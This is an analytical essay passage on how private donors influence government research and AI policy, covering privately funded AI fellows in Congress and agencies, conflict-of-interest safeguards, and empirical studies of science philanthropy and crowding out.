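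Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in Fortune, wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. "Covertly" is too strong, because the foundation had published the grant on its website, though few people in Washington would have looked there.

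One critic, the AI researcher Deborah Raji, told Politico that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers, which would entrench the few large companies able to meet the conditions. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on any policy in which their funder had an interest.

Levine denied that the foundation took part in choosing, training or placing fellows. In the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon said in its defence that it takes no policy positions and does not select fellows for their beliefs, and that the host office directs their work. Some of its fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI and against the more apocalyptic warnings about it. Nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional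 offices and six to Democratic ones.

Horizon has continued to operate under a Republican administration. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for students, invited applications for 2027 and described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. A similar Rutgers University notice listed salaries from $78,000 to over $190,000. Horizon also planned to run a careers workshop in Washington in August 2026 with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

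Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, but much of its funding is hard to trace to individual donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. About 59 per cent came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money to the charity and later recommend where it should go. The filings name the charity but not the donor, so it is unclear whether any of that money came from the people behind Good Ventures.

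### Access without a visible change in budgets

No public evidence connects a Schmidt-funded or Horizon fellow to an increase in any research budget. Several fellows worked close to funding decisions, but the Federation said its fellow at the Office of Management and Budget was there to improve the hiring of technical staff.

The Day One Project did campaign for spending, proposing a ten-year fund for new technology at $5 billion a year. The Tech Transparency Project points out that the proposal resembled a venture fund Schmidt was helping to build. The resemblance may indicate what Schmidt wanted, but it does not show that a fellow inside government advanced the idea.

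Schmidt had more direct ways to influence research budgets. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired Congress's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Winters notes that the commission called for large increases in AI research spending and later boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. A second investigation, Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, argues that Schmidt and his allies helped shape the 2022 law subsidising American chip-making, citing records of meetings, lobbying and donations. If Schmidt moved public money, his official chairmanship and ordinary lobbying explain it better than a few salaries do.

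The documented work of Horizon fellows has been more on regulation than on research. One fellow on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked in support of export controls. Another studied export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a bill in August 2025 that would give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

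Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, came closest to linking privately paid staff with agency budgets. In July 2024 he wrote to NSF and three other agencies about their AI staff. His letter to NSF (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) noted that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days of Biden's executive order on AI but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that outside fellows might have done the work, though he acknowledged that agencies could also have reassigned their own employees. He complained that NSF had requested another $66 million for AI without saying how many people it would need to hire, but he did not connect the request to any privately paid person.

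The additionality ratio is close to zero in the two IARPA cases, but it is unknown for these salaries because a fellow's advice could have changed a budget request without leaving a public record. The IPA requires a written agreement on the goals of each assignment, and Grassley asked OSTP for all of these agreements. Publishing them would at least show which fellows worked on budgets.

### Influence without accountability

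Voters can remove a president who appoints bad advisers, but they have no similar control over a foundation that decides which subjects deserve a fellow. Cruz argued that fellows might shape policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people". The donors also had business interests. Schmidt had invested in AI and defence companies, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic.

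A donor can have this kind of influence without giving a fellow instructions. Paying for 15 specialists in AI risk and none in, say, employment law changes which subjects an office can handle well. The effect can also outlast the grant. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge considers this a success, but a critic could object that donors gained lasting influence by paying a temporary salary.

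Defenders reply that government needs the help. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes that policymakers had already struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Companies have access whether or not foundations pay for fellows. Executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon sat on the AI commission that Schmidt chaired. An office without its own specialists will have to rely more on what such companies tell it.

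This is a good argument for having independent experts in government, but a weaker one for having experts whose salaries come from people with large stakes in AI companies. Officials also know whom a company's lobbyist represents, but they may not know who ultimately pays a colleague.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the least expensive protection but also the least developed. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the personnel office, and donor-advised funds hide individual donors even when a non-profit files all its forms. A rule requiring every fellow's host to publish the fellow's name, duties and largest funders would let outsiders look for conflicts of interest, though it would not prevent them.

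Recusal, which means staying out of a decision, prevents some conflicts of interest. It works well for a contract or grant that affects one company, but poorly for broad questions such as whether to regulate AI, which affect every company in the industry. A fellow hired for their knowledge of AI would have little left to do if they had to avoid everything that might affect a donor's AI investments.

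When donors pool their money, no single donor pays a particular person's salary. How well this limits a donor's influence depends on the size of its share. Schmidt Futures reportedly provided less than 30 per cent of the Day One fund. If it had given 30 per cent and then withdrawn, the fund could have lost about seven of its 24 fellows, enough to make host offices anxious to keep the donor happy. Pooling also fails if officials can approach one donor about a particular person, as the Aidinoff email suggests they did.

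An agency can avoid relying on private pay by reimbursing the outside employer for the salary. In 2021 Matheny, by then a White House official, used the IPA to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government repaid it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported, and critics alleged a conflict of interest. He replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Because of the repayments, no donor was paying for his White House work, though Open Philanthropy's grants had helped build the think tank that employed him.

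Refunds would not cost much. Salaries for 24 fellows would total less than $5 million a year, even at $190,000 each, which is near the top of Horizon's range. Winters, a critic of Schmidt, wants Congress to pay for more of this expertise so that agencies do not depend on outside groups. Schmidt Futures also says the country needs much more public funding for science.

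## What studies of many grants show about private money and public research

Eight cases can't show how often private money changes what governments study, because nobody picked them at random. People write about gifts that came before something large, such as the Rubin telescope, or that failed conspicuously, such as Sentinel. They seldom write about gifts that had no visible result. Suppose foundations pay for early research on 50 subjects and public agencies later fund ten of them. A history of only those ten would make the donors look far-sighted. But if agencies also funded one in five similar subjects that no donor had supported, the gifts didn't make public funding more likely.

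Donors also tend to choose subjects that governments are already moving towards. In 2007 the industrialist David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 million for cancer research, half of it for a new building. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) describes how the gift followed a shift towards applied, interdisciplinary cancer research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The scientists in the new institute already had more than 100 grants from NIH and foundations. Dividing the value of the NIH grants by Koch's gift would give a high leverage ratio, but it wouldn't show whether the gift led to any additional public funding.

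Studies of many grants include the forgettable ones. Most of them, though, describe where the money went without showing what it caused.

### The scale of private giving

The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* estimates that philanthropy paid for $27.0 billion of basic and applied research at US universities and non-profit institutes in 2024, or 21 per cent of the total. The federal government paid for $63.3 billion, about half, so private donors provided roughly 43 cents for every federal dollar.

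The private figure is the less certain of the two because it includes income from old endowments. Foundations and other non-profits directly provided only about 15 per cent of the total in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). In Issues in Science and Technology (2025), Robert Conn, a former president of the Kavli Foundation, and three colleagues estimated the endowment income for 2022 by assuming that a quarter of what universities spend on research from their own funds came from past gifts.

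That assumption matters a great deal. Murray, an economist at MIT, put philanthropy's share at almost 30 per cent for the 50 universities with the largest research budgets. She counted all of the universities' own research money as philanthropic. In 2009 these universities spent about $24.9 billion on research, including $4.3 billion of their own funds and $2.4 billion that came mainly from foundations. Counting only a quarter of their own funds would halve her result:

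(2.4 + 0.25 × 4.3) / 24.9 ≈ 14%

### Whether donors fill gaps

Murray also asked whether donors support research that the government neglects. She combined NSF's spending figures with a survey of gifts to universities, foundations' grant records and a list of major individual gifts. She sorted gifts above $10 million from 2005 to 2011 by field and compared them with federal funding for universities in 2008.

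| Field | Share of federal money | Share of large gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics, computing | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social science | 5% | 8% |

Donors gave 73 per cent of this money to applied fields (medicine, engineering and energy), compared with 56 per cent of federal money. The difference comes mainly from medicine. Without it, fundamental research gets 62 per cent of the gifts and 68 per cent of the federal money. Murray concluded that most donors add to well-funded fields instead of filling gaps.

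The comparison does not show whether donors followed Congress or Congress followed donors, and both may have been responding to the public's fear of cancer. The fields are also too broad to reveal small gaps. Murray acknowledges that the Gates Foundation transformed the funding of malaria research, which governments had neglected, but figures like these count malaria research only as part of medicine. A gift for an asteroid telescope would likewise count as physical science. Her results are a good reason to doubt that donors usually fill gaps, but they provide little evidence about the few donors who set out to reduce catastrophic risks.

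*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) uses the tax forms of US non-profit organisations from 2010 to 2019 to identify 926,124 grants to universities and research institutions, worth $208 billion. Annual giving reached about $30 billion, which the paper compares with NIH's budget. But only 30 to 40 per cent of gifts to universities are specifically for research, and grants explicitly for research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year.

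The study found that donors tend to give close to home and keep funding the same recipients. About 35 per cent of grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with an expected 5 per cent if donors ignored geography. Even 27 large foundations with a declared scientific mission gave an average of 30 per cent of their money in their own states. Some of this may reflect merit, since the 5 per cent benchmark does not adjust for quality and a Californian foundation, for example, has several excellent universities nearby.

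A donor that had supported an institution had a 69 per cent chance of giving to it again the following year. After seven years of continuous support, the chance was nearly 90 per cent, and the typical amount hardly changed. Two funders with one recipient in common were also 135 times as likely to share another as two funders chosen at random. Support from several foundations may therefore be weaker evidence of a group's quality than it seems, because the foundations may be following one another or drawing on the same contacts.

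These habits do not suggest a systematic search for neglected subjects, though a loyal donor could still be supporting a neglected subject. It is hard to check this from the tax forms, which identify the institution that received a grant much better than the research it paid for. The forms also omit gifts that individuals make directly. Shekhtman and colleagues did not match the grants with public spending on the same subjects, so their map cannot be used to tell whether private grants attract public money or displace it.

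### Whether donors reduce the government's risk

Foundations often say they "de-risk" research, meaning they pay for early work that may fail, so that public agencies can take over what succeeds. *Philanthropy plays a vital role in de-risking science investment*, by Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, supports this view. Graff Zivin drew on national statistics and more than 40 interviews with people at universities, research institutes, foundations and academies, and with former heads of government science agencies. He concluded that philanthropy is too small to replace federal funding but is more flexible and more willing to take risks.

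He also searched the stated purposes of grants in tax records for keywords from ten technology areas that Congress had labelled critical, including AI, robotics and biotechnology. The search found only about $130 million in grants for 2010–2020, less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution in 2026. Graff Zivin warns that his figure is probably too low, because donors describe most grants in less than a sentence and many early tax returns were not electronic. The undercount may be severe, given how much foundations spend on health research.

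Neither the interviews nor the $130 million shows that agencies took over what donors had started. A proper test would compare research topics that donors backed early with similar topics they did not back, and count how many of each later won public money. Graff Zivin did not attempt this comparison. People who run foundations and universities also have a stake in the answer.

The usual examples of philanthropic co-funding are successes. The Sloan Foundation gave an initial $8 million to a survey of the night sky that governments and donors have supported for over 25 years. In 2011 three foundations organised a meeting that led to the BRAIN Initiative, a large public and private brain research programme.

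A less famous case had the opposite result. Paul Allen and Nathan Myhrvold, both formerly of Microsoft, gave more than $30 million for a group of radio telescopes in California to search for signals from other civilisations. According to Murray, federal funders cut their support because the telescopes had not performed as well as expected, and a state budget crisis reduced other funds. Allen then gave more. The donors took a risk that the government might otherwise have taken, but their gifts did not lead to a lasting public programme.

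### The price of changing a scientist's subject

A donor who earmarks a gift hopes the money will lead researchers to study something different. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money this takes by studying calls in which NIH sets aside money, usually $2–3 million, for a named topic. Scientists can ignore these calls and propose their own ideas through NIH's ordinary competitions, so Myers could infer from their choices how much they dislike changing direction.

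Myers examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, the chance that the scientist applied was roughly one in 1,800. His method had three main steps:

- Software compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier articles and scored their similarity, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both.
- He estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer. He adjusted for the number of rivals each scientist could expect, because a large prize attracts more competitors and this can hide its appeal.
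- He compared the two effects to find how much extra money would make up for a given loss of similarity.

Similarity mattered much more than money. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that 10 per cent more expected funding moves a scientist's work by about 1 per cent on the similarity scale, an elasticity of about 0.1. Moving it by one standard deviation requires about four times as much funding.

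That shift is small in practice. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers gives three possible next projects, ranging from one standard deviation closer to that work than average to one standard deviation further away. All three are still research on viruses: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

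In an article for a wider audience, Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 per cent change of direction. The chance of winning affects this calculation:

expected funding = chance of winning × size of grant

Take a programme of $20 million, the amount NSF planned for SLES. There are several ways to offer the money.

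| Offer | Expected funding per applicant | What the programme buys |
|---|---|---|
| 20 grants of $1 million; one applicant in four wins | $250,000 | 20 projects, mostly by people already close to the subject |
| 5 grants of $4 million, promised to chosen scientists | $4 million | 5 scientists who change direction by 30% |
| 1 grant of $16 million; one applicant in four wins | $4 million | 1 scientist who changes direction by 30%, with $4 million left over |

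The first 11 SLES awards averaged about $1 million, similar to the first offer. By Myers's figures, an award of that size would not persuade a typical control engineer to take up language models. A $5 million gift alone could pay for one 30 per cent change.

This example is probably too pessimistic for AI. Medical researchers use laboratory equipment that often costs over $100,000 apiece, so a computer scientist may need less money to switch. The $4 million figure is also partly an extrapolation, because it is more than NIH set aside for a typical call. Most importantly, it describes an average scientist, while a small programme needs only perhaps 20 good applicants, some of whom may already be looking for a reason to move. Doctoral students have less to give up, so fellowships may be a cheaper way to start a new field.

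Targeted grants have some effect on their winners. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved closer to the topic of the call. He wrote in 2019 that these changes faded after four to five years, but in his 2023 lecture slides he described the changes of direction as persistent. The follow-up in the published study's appendix covers only five years, so it can't show whether the changes last much longer.

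Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted research may be worth it, because the calls attract more productive scientists. In a later survey, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on other researchers. Overall, a grant's design seemed to affect who would apply more than what recipients would do with it, which fits Myers's earlier finding. Soros's $500 emergency grants achieved a lot partly because they let scientists continue the research they were already doing.

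### Private money that goes through Congress

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) is one of the few statistical tests of whether private money changes public research budgets. It examines patient groups that lobby for research on rare diseases, and compares lobbying and NIH funding for 955 diseases between 1998 and 2008.

The groups' lobbying helped produce what the researchers call soft earmarks, passages in congressional reports that urge NIH to study a particular disease. Lobbying worked best when the science had recently advanced or deaths had risen. NIH then seems to have responded mainly through targeted calls like those Myers studied. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, lobbying and earmarks affected 3 to 15 per cent of new spending on rare diseases, which received less than a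 third of NIH's grants. If those grants were of average size, lobbying and earmarks affected less than 5 per cent of all new NIH spending.

NIH officials can also make a request less specific. Myers notes that after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included it in a broader call for research on dangerous pathogens.

Advocacy for one disease may reduce funding for others. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best found that diseases with more advocacy received more money, but that the NIH budget shifted away from groups that could not afford to lobby. The Los Angeles Times (2012) named cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia among the diseases that lost out. A donor who pays for lobbying on pandemics could likewise increase spending on pandemics without increasing total research spending. Whether that is a good result depends on what the agency cuts.

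### Crowding out in both directions

Most research on crowding out asks whether public grants discourage private donors. The findings range from almost complete crowding out to crowding in, where grants attract more donations. Public grants may attract other funding to university research. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood) estimates that each extra federal dollar for the life sciences brought in another 33 cents from other sources, including state governments. *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price, 2023) examines every private donation to one public university between 1938 and 2012. When the university won NSF grants, more people gave, but the average gift was smaller.

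A donor who wants to steer a government needs to know how private donations affect government grants, which fewer economists have studied than the reverse. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, tested both effects with the tax returns of many non-profit organisations. Government grants attracted private donations, especially to young charities, perhaps because donors took a grant as a sign of quality. He found no evidence that private donations changed government grants. Estimates in an earlier version of the paper suggested that donations reduced grants, but they were not statistically significant.

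This is mildly reassuring, but Heutel measured government grants to the charity that had received the donations. An agency could keep its grant to that charity and still cut the rest of its spending on the same subject. His study also covers charities in general, few of which do research on dangerous technologies.

Foreign aid is a closer parallel, because donors often give money directly to a government for a named purpose. Heutel mentions a widespread worry that large private grants for global health, including the Gates Foundation's, lead local governments to spend less. Economists have tested this by tracking governments' own spending as aid rises and falls, with conflicting results. One difficulty is that when a donor pays a charity to run clinics, the money may never appear in the health ministry's accounts, and a researcher who expects it there could mistake its absence for a cut in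 government spending.

The comparison with an earmarked gift to an American agency also fails in several ways:

- **Size.** Aid can pay for much of a poor country's health budget. Open Philanthropy's $5 million was less than 1 per cent of what NSF spends on AI in a year, so NSF had little reason to revise its overall plans.
- **Control.** A government may be able to move money between ministries. An American agency has to work within what Congress has voted, although its officials can often move money between programmes on related subjects.
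- **Duration.** Ministries can come to rely on aid that arrives every year. A single gift gives an agency less reason to change its own budget.
- **Existing spending.** A ministry usually has a malaria budget that it can cut. An agency that spends nothing on a new subject has nothing to withdraw.

Existing spending is probably the most useful guide for a donor. But an agency with no programme could still postpone one it would otherwise have started, and this would be very hard to detect.

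### Whether foundations could replace public money

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting federal funding for basic and applied research by 37 per cent, by the Science Philanthropy Alliance's estimate. If the cut had fallen evenly, universities and non-profit institutes would have lost about $23 billion a year:

0.37 × $63.3 billion ≈ $23 billion

To replace that, donors would have had to increase their support by more than 85 per cent. Foundations said they could not. Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that they can "fill gaps, not gulfs". France Córdova, the president of the Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025), said that "no single sector can carry the weight of the scientific enterprise alone". Foundations have an interest in saying this, because Congress might cut more if it believed that donors would step in,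 but the 85 per cent figure supports their claim.

Nearly 80 per cent of the funders who answered an Alliance survey in 2025 were changing their grants or considering it. Physics Today described several of the changes:

- The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers.
- The Simons Foundation offered $45 million to help institutions in New York state hire 55 junior academics, and added $33.7 million to two other programmes.
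- The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or been delayed.
- The Kavli Foundation planned to support up to 20 scientists whose research had been disrupted, instead of five.

The amounts in this list total about $135 million, or 0.6 per cent of $23 billion. Other funders acted too, but some of the money was probably not new. For instance, the Moore Foundation's $55 million came out of the roughly $210 million it spent on science that year, so other research may have received less.

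Congress rejected most of the cuts, so the full test never happened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, NIH received 1 per cent more for 2026 than for the year before. Demand for private money has still stayed high. URA's *Research Policy Forum on Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026) reports that academics increasingly turn to foundations as competition for federal grants grows.

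The episode is some evidence of how donors behave when public money is at risk. If the 33-cent effect worked in reverse, a cut of $23 billion would have reduced other funding by nearly $8 billion. The foundations that Physics Today interviewed increased their support instead. Some smaller ones chose subjects the administration had singled out, such as climate change, which is closer to filling gaps than most of the giving Murray studied. They concentrated on keeping young researchers employed, perhaps because they could afford to.

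Foundations could replace public money much more easily in a small field. Quadrature alone has committed more than three times NOAA's 2023 budget for solar geoengineering and related research. In a field that small, a donor can keep research going after a government withdraws, and officials who know this may find it easier to withdraw.
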